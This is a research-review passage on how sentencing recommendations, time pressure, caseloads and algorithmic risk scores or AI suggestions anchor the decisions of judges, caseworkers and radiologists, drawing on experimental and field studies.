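The cleanest test is to remove the recommendation from the reports some judges receive. Hine, McWilliams and Pease did this in a 1978 experiment in England with 108 magistrates, who sentence people for less serious crimes. Campbell and colleagues report that 46 magistrates sentenced 12 sample cases using reports without recommendations, while another group used reports that included them. The recommendations affected the sentences. A similar 1979 study by Thorpe found that a report with a recommendation tended to have more influence than one with only the facts.

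These experiments show that a recommendation can change a decision when the facts stay the same, which cannot be established from concurrence rates. But the summary by Campbell and colleagues does not report how large the change was, so it provides no estimate of pass-through. The cases were also hypothetical, and a magistrate with no plea deal to honour may have been freer to follow the officer's recommendation than a judge in Brooklyn was.

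The influence may not have led to worse decisions, since the recommendations seem to have contained some useful information. Carter and Wilkins report a study of 11,638 people whom California courts put on probation between 1956 and 1958. The courts later revoked probation for 27 percent of those whom officers had recommended for probation and 37 percent of those whom officers had recommended against it. Part of the gap may exist because officers supervised people less patiently after advising against probation.

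About 63 percent of the people who received probation against the officers' advice completed it, so always following that advice would have denied probation to people who could succeed on it. In Iowa, judges gave probation to 57 repeat offenders whom officers wanted in custody. By the time of the study, Campbell and colleagues found that 15 had faced new charges or broken their conditions and 22 had finished successfully. Most of the others were still under supervision. Whether someone completes probation does not show what punishment the original crime deserved.

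### The facts behind the number

Without the recommendation, the judge still has the rest of the officer's report. O'Leary analysed nearly 200 internal policy documents from the agencies that write these reports for state courts, and she divides the officers' work into choosing topics, finding facts and interpreting them. Officers have a lot of freedom at each stage. Seventeen states allow them to include any information they consider relevant to the sentence. Some agencies' questionnaires ask defendants about suicide attempts, childhood abuse, the reasons for a divorce or how satisfied they are with their partner. Officers may also have to describe the defendant's attitude to the crime and say why the defendant committed it.

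O'Leary argues that these choices build a punitive view of defendants into a document that courts treat as neutral. The officer's portrayal of the defendant, punitive or not, can influence even a judge who gives the recommended number no weight. With such a judge, an experiment that removed only the number would correctly find no anchoring but would miss the officer's influence.

The facts in a report can also lead a judge to depart from its recommendation. In one of Enright's cases, the judge had promised a man probation for selling marijuana, and the officer recommended probation too. But the report quoted the man as saying that he had earned $100 a week selling the drug, including in the two months since his arrest. The judge decided that the man should spend six months in jail before probation, and the man withdrew his plea.

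In another case, the officer's supervisor recommended custody for a repeat drunk driver, although the report confirmed that the man's job supported two children. The judge phoned the supervisor to ask for a more lenient recommendation. The supervisor refused, and the judge imposed two months in jail followed by probation anyway. The supervisor thought the judge was worried by press coverage of lenient sentences for drunk drivers and had wanted to protect his reputation. A judge can therefore use a recommendation as cover for a decision already made, which would also raise the concurrence rate.

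More thorough reports may carry more weight. Enright scored each report from 0 to 1 on five points, such as whether the officer had interviewed a relative and contacted the arresting officer or the complainant. The 47 reports he credited with changing a promise averaged 0.81, against 0.73 for 33 reports whose recommendations failed to change one. But officers may have worked harder on cases where the sentence was still open, so thoroughness itself may not have persuaded anyone. Enright also cites John Hogarth's 1971 study of Ontario magistrates, which found that busy urban ones often skimmed reports and sometimes read only the summary at the end.

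Federal officers also interpret the facts when they calculate the guideline range. They start from a base level for the offence and raise or lower it for the details of the case. In a University of Maryland master's thesis, *Federal Probation Officers and Sentencing Disparity*, Mullaly (2024) examined whether officers made these adjustments differently depending on the defendant's race, ethnicity or gender. Mullaly used regression and matched defendants who were similar in other recorded respects, and found mixed support for the prediction that officers treated the groups differently. A difference between matched defendants could come from biased calculations or from details missing from the data, and the comparison alone cannot show which adjustments were wrong.

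A federal judge who rejects a probation officer's recommended sentence may still start from the officer's calculation of the guideline range. A sentence recorded in official statistics as within that range may therefore also reflect agreement with the officer's reading of the facts.

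## Does time pressure or a heavy caseload make the pull stronger?

A judge can read a recommended sentence in seconds, but reading and weighing the report behind it takes far longer, so busy judges might lean more on the number. The usual argument relies on the insufficient-adjustment explanation of anchoring, which holds that moving away from an anchor takes effort, so a person with less time stops closer to it. John Hogarth observed that busy Ontario magistrates skimmed their presentence reports, which fits the argument, although a magistrate who skims a report may ignore its recommendation too.

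Being short of time can mean several things. A *deadline* limits the time for one decision, *mental load* diverts some of a person's attention to another task, and *fatigue* builds up over hours of work. Caseload pressure, or having more cases than one can examine at the usual depth, may involve all three. But it also leaves a judge choices that a deadline removes, such as rushing the easy cases, postponing the hard ones or encouraging the lawyers to settle.

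### When thinking costs time

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested a precise version of the argument. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. She accepts any change that makes the estimate more plausible and occasionally one that makes it less so. She can therefore move back and forth, but on average she approaches the answer she would reach with unlimited time. The first few changes bring most of the improvement, and every change takes time, so she does best to stop when the total cost is lowest:

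total cost = cost of the remaining error + (number of adjustments × cost of one adjustment)

Suppose a prosecutor demands 36 months for a burglary, and the judge would settle on 20 with unlimited time to think. For simplicity, assume that each adjustment she makes from 36 halves the remaining distance to 20, and that each month of remaining error adds one point to a penalty. Each adjustment also adds 1.5 points on a quiet day, or 6 on a busy day because other defendants are waiting.

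| Adjustments | Sentence (months) | Remaining error (months) | Total cost, quiet day | Total cost, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 25 |

The judge does best to make three adjustments on the quiet day, which lead to a sentence of 22 months, but only one on the busy day, which leads to 28 months. The weight she puts on the demand rises from 0.125 to 0.5, although neither the case nor the demand has changed.

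Lieder and colleagues suggest that anchoring may be a rational use of limited time. This is less reassuring in court, where relying on an anchor can save the judge time but add six months to the defendant's sentence.

To test the model, the researchers penalized slow answers but set no deadline. Online participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, after seeing the timetable and ten earlier departures. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost points for inaccurate predictions. In one experiment, 43 participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, the anchor. Their predictions then covered 37.2 percent of the distance from the anchor to the actual departure time without the time penalty, and 28.2 percent with it. In another experiment, with no supplied anchor, the time penalty reduced the adjustment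 from 50.7 to 31.0 percent.

A penalty for time spent resembles a caseload more closely than a deadline does, because a judge with a full list takes each extra minute on one case from another. But Lieder and colleagues inferred the adjustment from how closely predictions followed the actual departure times. Someone who only glances at the timetable will make predictions that follow those times less closely, even without an anchor. A more direct test would check whether a time penalty widens the gap between predictions made after an early anchor and after a late one. That gap averaged about two minutes, but the figure combines all the conditions.

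### Deadlines and mental load

In classic work on mental load, Epley and Gilovich reported in 2006 that people adjusted less from anchors they had thought of themselves when they had to remember a string of eight letters while answering.

Later researchers could not confirm the effect of load. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three replications of Epley and Gilovich's work with 657 participants. Anchoring appeared reliably, but they found no evidence that mental load changed its strength, whether people supplied the anchor themselves or got it from the experimenter. They could have missed a small effect, particularly if only some of the participants took part in the test of load. FORRT's atlas entry for the 2006 article, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists one other replication,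 which also failed, but it tested whether a warning reduces anchoring, not the effect of load.

Röseler and colleagues found almost no link between time pressure and anchoring in four studies of the idea that anchoring occurs because people adjust too little from an initial number.

Those studies asked about things like the height of a redwood. Ten more seconds may barely help someone who doesn't know the answer and has nothing to consult. With extra time, though, a judge who has read only half a file, or a reviewer who hasn't checked the answer on the screen, could find something that contradicts the number. Experiments on AI advice test this situation better because they usually give participants evidence to examine.

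### AI advice under a time limit

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students had passed or failed a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and an AI model's prediction. The experimenters told them the model was 85 percent accurate, but secretly reversed its correct prediction for eight of the 36 students. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early, so they could not save time by rushing.

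In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants agreed with 52 percent of the reversed verdicts when they had 10 seconds and 33 percent when they had 25. A line fitted to all four time limits gives a difference of about 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 27. The researchers conclude that extra time reduces anchoring.

Ordinary mistakes could also explain this result. People in a hurry make more mistakes with or without an AI model, and when there are only two possible answers, anyone who answers wrongly on a case the model got wrong has also agreed with the model. The experiment had no group that worked under the same limits without advice, so it can't distinguish these mistakes from greater reliance on the advice.

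Rastogi and colleagues' own definition of anchoring shows why this matters. They describe it as giving the AI verdict more weight than probability theory allows. If passing and failing were equally likely beforehand, a simplified version of their formula is:

odds that the verdict is right = (odds implied by the model's accuracy)^β ÷ (odds against the verdict from the facts)

Here β is 1 for someone who weighs the verdict correctly and greater than 1 for someone who anchors on it. A worker who believes that the model is 85 percent accurate starts with odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7. Suppose that 25 seconds of reading turns up facts that favour the opposite answer by 8 to 1. The odds that the verdict is right are then 5.7 ÷ 8, or 0.7, and she should reject it. If she has only 10 seconds and finds evidence of 4 to 1, the odds are 1.4 and she should accept it. Her β is 1 in both cases. She follows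 the wrong verdict more often in a hurry because she knows less, and because the experimenters overstated the model's accuracy. (The verdicts in the test were right only 58 percent of the time.)

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) did include people without advice. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Half of the 316 participants in the main experiment saw two clocks, one for the whole 20-minute session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. They could keep working on an alien after its 60 seconds ran out.

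Among participants who saw the recommendation from the start, the clocks cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41 and raised the share of wrong or second-best recommendations they accepted from 41 to 59 percent. Their accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74 on a scale that gave half marks for the second-best medicine. Accuracy among participants without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51, so the advantage of having recommendations grew from 0.11 to 0.23 under time pressure.

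The increase did not appear in every group. Among participants who gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation, acceptance of bad recommendations went from 36 to 44 percent, but the evidence for a rise was only marginal. Among those who saw the recommendation first for some aliens, afterwards for others and not at all for the rest, the rate went from 50 to 44 percent.

Cao and colleagues (2023), whose results Swaroop and colleagues summarise, studied only people who answered before they saw the advice. Giving them less time for their first answer did not consistently make them rely on the advice more. Giving them less time to revise that answer usually made them rely on the advice less. One explanation is that people in a hurry stay close to the answer they start with, whether it is the recommendation or their own.

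In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without clocks. Participants who saw the advice first accepted 51 percent of bad recommendations without the clocks and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. After working with a clock, participants kept up their faster pace when it was removed. If judges do the same, comparing a judge's busy weeks with the quiet weeks that follow will understate the effect of being busy.

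The most recent of these experiments is also the closest to sentencing, because experienced professionals made numerical judgments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with a working AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, and the software blurred them after 7.5 seconds.

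| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI system's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Reliance score (0 = ignored, 1 = copied) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments that gave way to a wrong figure | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

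The experts gave the AI system's figure more weight under the countdown, and the rise in the reliance score was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017). This may have been reasonable, because the countdown made their own estimates less accurate while the quality of the system's figure stayed the same.

The formula for the best weight gives a rough idea of how much more weight the experts should have given the AI system's figure under the countdown. Suppose that 0.41 was the best weight without the countdown. The ratio of that weight to the weight on the experts' own estimates is 0.41 ÷ 0.59, or 0.69. This ratio should grow in proportion to the experts' error variance, which rose by a factor of about (15.3 ÷ 13.6)², or 1.27. The new ratio is 0.88, which corresponds to a weight of 0.47, close to the experts' actual weight of 0.48. The calculation assumes that the experts' errors were independent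 of the AI system's, and 0.41 may have been too high or too low to begin with. Still, the experts increased their weight on the figure by about as much as was sensible.

The reliance score may also exaggerate the change. It compares each expert's final answer with an estimate from an earlier round, and people who judge the same image twice rarely give the same answer. The score counts any difference as reliance on the AI system, even when the expert moved away from the system's figure. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so a countdown could raise the score even among experts who ignored the figure. An experiment that randomly varied the displayed figure, as the German researchers varied the prosecutor's demand, would avoid this problem.

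Some genetic tests require tumour cells to make up at least 25 percent of a sample. Rosbach and colleagues separately counted the clearest mistakes, in which an expert first put an image on the correct side of that threshold and then followed a wrong AI figure to the other side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. These estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure made the mistakes more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily have produced that difference.

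*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier article on the same 28 experts, shows much the same result as the 2026 article if the experts simply took a weighted average of their own estimate and the AI system's figure. The 2024 article concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that matches one's existing opinion. For estimates that were clearly wrong, it measured how the distance between the expert's final answer and the AI system's figure depended on the distance between the expert's first estimate and that figure. The coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under the countdown. If the experts were averaging, this coefficient is one minus the weight on the AI system's figure, so that weight rose from 0.35 to 0.44.

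Other research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits made people depend more on automation (Rice and co-authors, 2008), another in which people relied on it less when time was critical (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), and a third in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring in consumers' price judgments (Zong and Guo, 2022). Hurrying people seems fairly likely to make them follow advice more when they see it first and still have evidence to check. It is much less clear whether they then move further than the advice justifies.

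### Busy courts

Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists in a real laboratory have many specimens to get through, rather than a time limit on each one. Judges also have heavy caseloads, and several researchers have studied what happens when those caseloads grow or shrink.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), by the legal scholar Bert Huang, examines a surge of immigration appeals that began in 2002 in two federal appeals courts, the Second Circuit in New York and the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. Both courts then became less likely to reverse trial judges in civil cases unrelated to immigration. This is evidence of deference, and it is the closest finding in court research to a recommendation gaining influence under a heavy caseload. But the appeals judges were reviewing another judge's reasoned decision, which they often have a legal duty to respect, while a trial judge has no such duty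 toward a prosecutor's demand.

In *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System* (2016), Crystal Yang studied judicial vacancies on the federal trial courts. To isolate the effect of having too few judges, she used vacancies that arose because judges died or became eligible for a pension. Prosecutors dropped more cases during vacancies, and the defendants they did prosecute were more likely to plead guilty and less likely to go to prison. Her study measures charging decisions and plea bargaining, not anchoring, but it suggests that concurrence rates could rise in busy courts simply because more cases end in a deal.

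In *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (2020), Christoph Engel and Keren Weinshall studied Israeli judges whose caseloads fell for reasons close to chance. These judges put more work into each remaining case. This supports the first step of the usual argument, that busy judges spend less effort on a case, but does not test the second, that less effort leaves the decision closer to a suggested number. Part of the effect of a heavy caseload may also be that cases wait longer for the same amount of attention.

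The best-known study of tired judges is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They analysed 1,112 rulings on requests from Israeli prisoners, mostly for parole. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easier option of refusing.

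Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come at the end of a session, and they succeeded less often at any time of day. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that scheduling could produce part of the decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will mostly issue refusals then. The study is therefore weak evidence about fatigue. It provides no evidence about anchoring, because it did not vary any number the judges saw.

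None of these four studies measured how far a recommendation moves judges at different caseloads, so we don't know whether a heavy caseload strengthens or weakens the pull, or by how much. A hurried judge might accept the officer's figure without checking the report, but she might also ignore it and impose her usual sentence for a burglary. A heavy caseload also gives judges practice, which might weaken the pull. In Maryland, worksheet mistakes had little detectable effect on sentences for property crimes, possibly because the judges knew such cases well.

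Researchers could use Maryland's worksheets to estimate the effect of caseload, since the mistakes occurred in both busy and quiet periods. They would compare the pass-through of mistakes in the half of cases that judges decided under the heaviest caseloads with that in the other half. Even with nearly 10,000 drug cases, the estimate would be rough. For months wrongly added, the standard error of the pass-through was about 0.03 in the full sample, so the difference between two halves would have a standard error of about 0.07. The difference would have to be roughly 0.13 to reach statistical significance. If pass-through doubled from 0.13 in quiet periods to 0.27 in busy ones, researchers would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase, and they would almost certainly miss a rise from 0.18 to 0.22.

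## Do experts follow a number more or less when an algorithm produces it?

In many courts, some of the numbers judges see now come from an algorithm. Judges may trust such a number because it looks objective, or discount it because they think the algorithm misses things they know about the defendant. Researchers call the second reaction *algorithm aversion*, a term they often use for people who stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The opposite error, relying too much on automated advice, is called *automation bias*.

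### How a risk score reaches a judge

A *risk score* ranks people by how likely they are to do something, such as commit another crime or miss a court date. Most scores in criminal justice come from a checklist. Its designers look through past cases for facts associated with the outcome and give each fact points.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky introduced in 2011 for people awaiting trial. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a previous misdemeanor conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no proof of sufficient means of support (1) would score 12. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this defendant would be a moderate risk. A court officer told the judge the risk level over the phone, but not the points.

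The risk level is a prediction, and someone still has to decide what to recommend to the judge. A state can use the same checklist to recommend release for everyone who scores below 14 points or only for those who score below 4. Most research on these tools measures the combined effect of the prediction and the recommendation.

### Virginia's low-risk box

In the 1990s, Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to free beds for violent ones. The state's sentencing commission built a checklist that predicted new felony convictions, and from July 2002 courts used it statewide for drug, theft and fraud cases in which the guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box directly beneath the guideline range on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

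Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants on either side of the risk-score cutoff. Defendants one point apart are nearly the same, but only the one who qualifies is recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

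A separate tool for sex offenders could raise the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Among the tools in these studies, it comes closest to an algorithm that proposes a longer sentence. Defendants just above a cutoff received sentences 34 percent longer than defendants just below it.

The recommendations therefore changed sentences, though perhaps not because judges believed the scores. Virginia judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, and a ticked recommendation made a lighter sentence count as inside them. Some of the effect is probably deference to the guidelines system. Lawyers also had the scores during plea negotiations, so prosecutors may have caused some of the change.

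Even so, fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative punishment received one. Total incarceration in these cases did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth raised a defendant's risk score on the checklist, whereas judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened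 sentences for the young. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from the tool depends on how much leniency young defendants deserve, which a prediction of reoffending can't determine.

### Kentucky kept the score and added advice

Kentucky's experience helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges there could already be told a defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, with no change to the risk checklist. About 90 percent of defendants qualified, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent without money bail.

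Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 bail decisions to compare low- and moderate-risk cases, which the recommendation covered, with high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. Release without money bail rose by about half in the low- and moderate-risk cases, even though judges already knew the risk level. This suggests that the recommendation affected judges' decisions for reasons beyond the information it gave about risk.

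The law also required judges to discuss the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself, among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. She also found that release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that they were low-risk.

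Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame for a release with the legislature. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. This explanation doesn't involve anchoring, and it may not require an algorithm, since a law that recommended release for everyone without a pending case might have worked just as well.

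Judges could override the recommendation with a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", and they often did. The share of covered defendants who avoided money bail rose by about half from 32 percent, so roughly half still faced it. According to Albright, judges also departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

The effects were smaller elsewhere. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that abruptly adopted risk scores. Releases that required no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but both effects disappeared within two months. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on AI and judges and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects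 on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature.

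The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published counts from slightly updated data, which give these rates:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
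|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release on a signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of hearings with or without the recommendation, but seeing it changed which defendants had to pay. Without it, the rates of cash bail for the two kinds of defendant differed by 28 percentage points, because the judge and the formula often agreed. With it, they differed by 40. The extra 12 points are the recommendation's influence, roughly equivalent to a pass-through of 0.12. Maryland's faulty worksheets had a pass-through of about 0.20 in drug cases, though a choice between two options isn't strictly comparable with a number of months.

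The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 percent of the hearings where the judge never saw it. Showing the judge the recommendation raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody knows how a defendant would have behaved if the judge had chosen release instead of bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error:

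error rate = share released who then offend or miss court + share given cash bail who would have behaved if released

The court cannot observe the second share, but it equals the share of all defendants who would behave if released, minus the share who were released and did behave. Random assignment makes the share who would behave if released the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The difference then depends only on quantities the court can observe.

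By this measure, seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved. A large language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested as a replacement for the judge would also have done worse, but their paper dates from October 2024, and current models are much stronger.

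### Do overrides improve decisions?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges detained 12 percent of the defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining. Still, they responded to the algorithm, as the release rate dropped by 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

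A lenient judge will see more released defendants get into trouble than a strict one, however good the judge's predictions are. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate how defendants detained by one judge would have behaved if released.

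The overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The one in ten who did better than the algorithm were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The others gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

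This result seems to contradict the Wisconsin one because the two studies tested the algorithm differently. Dane County's formula recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants and the judge imposed it on about 25 percent, so the formula did worse than the judge partly because it was stricter. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and compared only how well the judges and the algorithm identified risky defendants. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than most judges and still recommend cash bail too often. The mid-Atlantic judges also usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report.

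Public pressure made judges follow the algorithm more without making them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for reelection were much more likely to accept a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and release decisions soon returned to normal. This fits Albright's account of blame, since releasing someone against the algorithm's advice is especially risky for a judge during a campaign.

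### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

None of these recommendations was known to be faulty. The closest match to Maryland's worksheet errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records to reflect the risk that someone will report the family again or that the child will be placed in care outside the home. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen shows a flag and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

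The county later discovered that the software had been reading some entries in families' histories as zero. Many scores were therefore wrong, usually by a little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared the workers' decisions with the displayed score and the correct one.

The workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, although the workers had never seen the correct scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. They investigated reports that deserved a flag about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The outcomes of the investigations supported these choices. Among investigated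 families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the others.

The workers overruled individual scores that didn't fit the case. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's own system, where it was still correct. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. But they don't seem to have noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score.

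Workers were less clearly successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66 percent of all flagged reports, so they seem to have caught some of the errors. But in a 2022 follow-up with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had a correct score and no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged reports, and those investigations less often led to help for the family. Only 41 reports were wrongly flagged, and the difference in investigations was not statistically significant by the researchers' own threshold. Still, it suggests some automation bias where disagreeing with the tool took extra work.

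Maryland's worksheet errors carried over in part into drug sentences, but in Allegheny County, scores that were too low seem to have done almost no harm. This may be partly because the low scores were tied to the family's record, which a worker could see. The fault could only erase history that a family actually had, so the scores that came out too low tended to belong to families with a troubling record. A Maryland clerk's copying mistake had no connection with the crime, and nothing in the file would have made the wrong range look odd unless someone rechecked the table.

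The tool did influence the workers. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the share of reports deserving a flag that were investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent after its introduction, even though the fault often kept the flag off the screen. Most of those reports still had fairly high scores. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that workers may have learned from the tool to pay more attention to a family's history. If so, a wrong number could do less damage, because the tool had also changed how workers judged a case.

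### Radiologists and false suggestions

Doctors followed wrong suggestions much more readily. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

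In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI system and once without. The last two columns below cover the scans where the system raised a false alarm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false alarm shown |
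|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The striking fall among very experienced mammogram readers may overstate the AI system's influence, because it compares images with right suggestions to different images with wrong ones. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder, the radiologists would have misread some of them anyway. The aneurysm experiment avoids this problem because the same people also read the same scans without help, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings.

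*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The test was also close to a worst case, since ten correct answers in a row built the readers' trust before the system began making errors 30 percent of the time.

Experience helped reduce anchoring in both experiments, but the German sentencing studies found little sign that it did so for judges. The difference may arise because radiologists, unlike judges, can often learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether they were right.

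### Deference or aversion?

Partial deference is more common. In almost every study here, decisions moved toward the algorithm's recommendation, but judges and caseworkers also often rejected it. Rejection alone doesn't show an aversion to algorithms, since a judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may fully accept the algorithm's prediction but disagree about what should follow from it.

None of these studies gave some experts a number from an algorithm and others the same number from a person, so they can't show whether judges trust an algorithm's number less than a probation officer's. The court tools also didn't propose a sentence in months with reasons attached, as a probation officer does and a language model now could. Such a recommendation might influence judges more than a ticked box does.

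How much experts defer to an algorithm seems to depend a good deal on the type of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, such as reading a scan or finding a fault in a cockpit, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned forecasts of what people will do. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI system may reasonably suspect that she has missed something on the image. A judge defers less to a score because she knows that nobody can be sure whether a defendant will come back to court.

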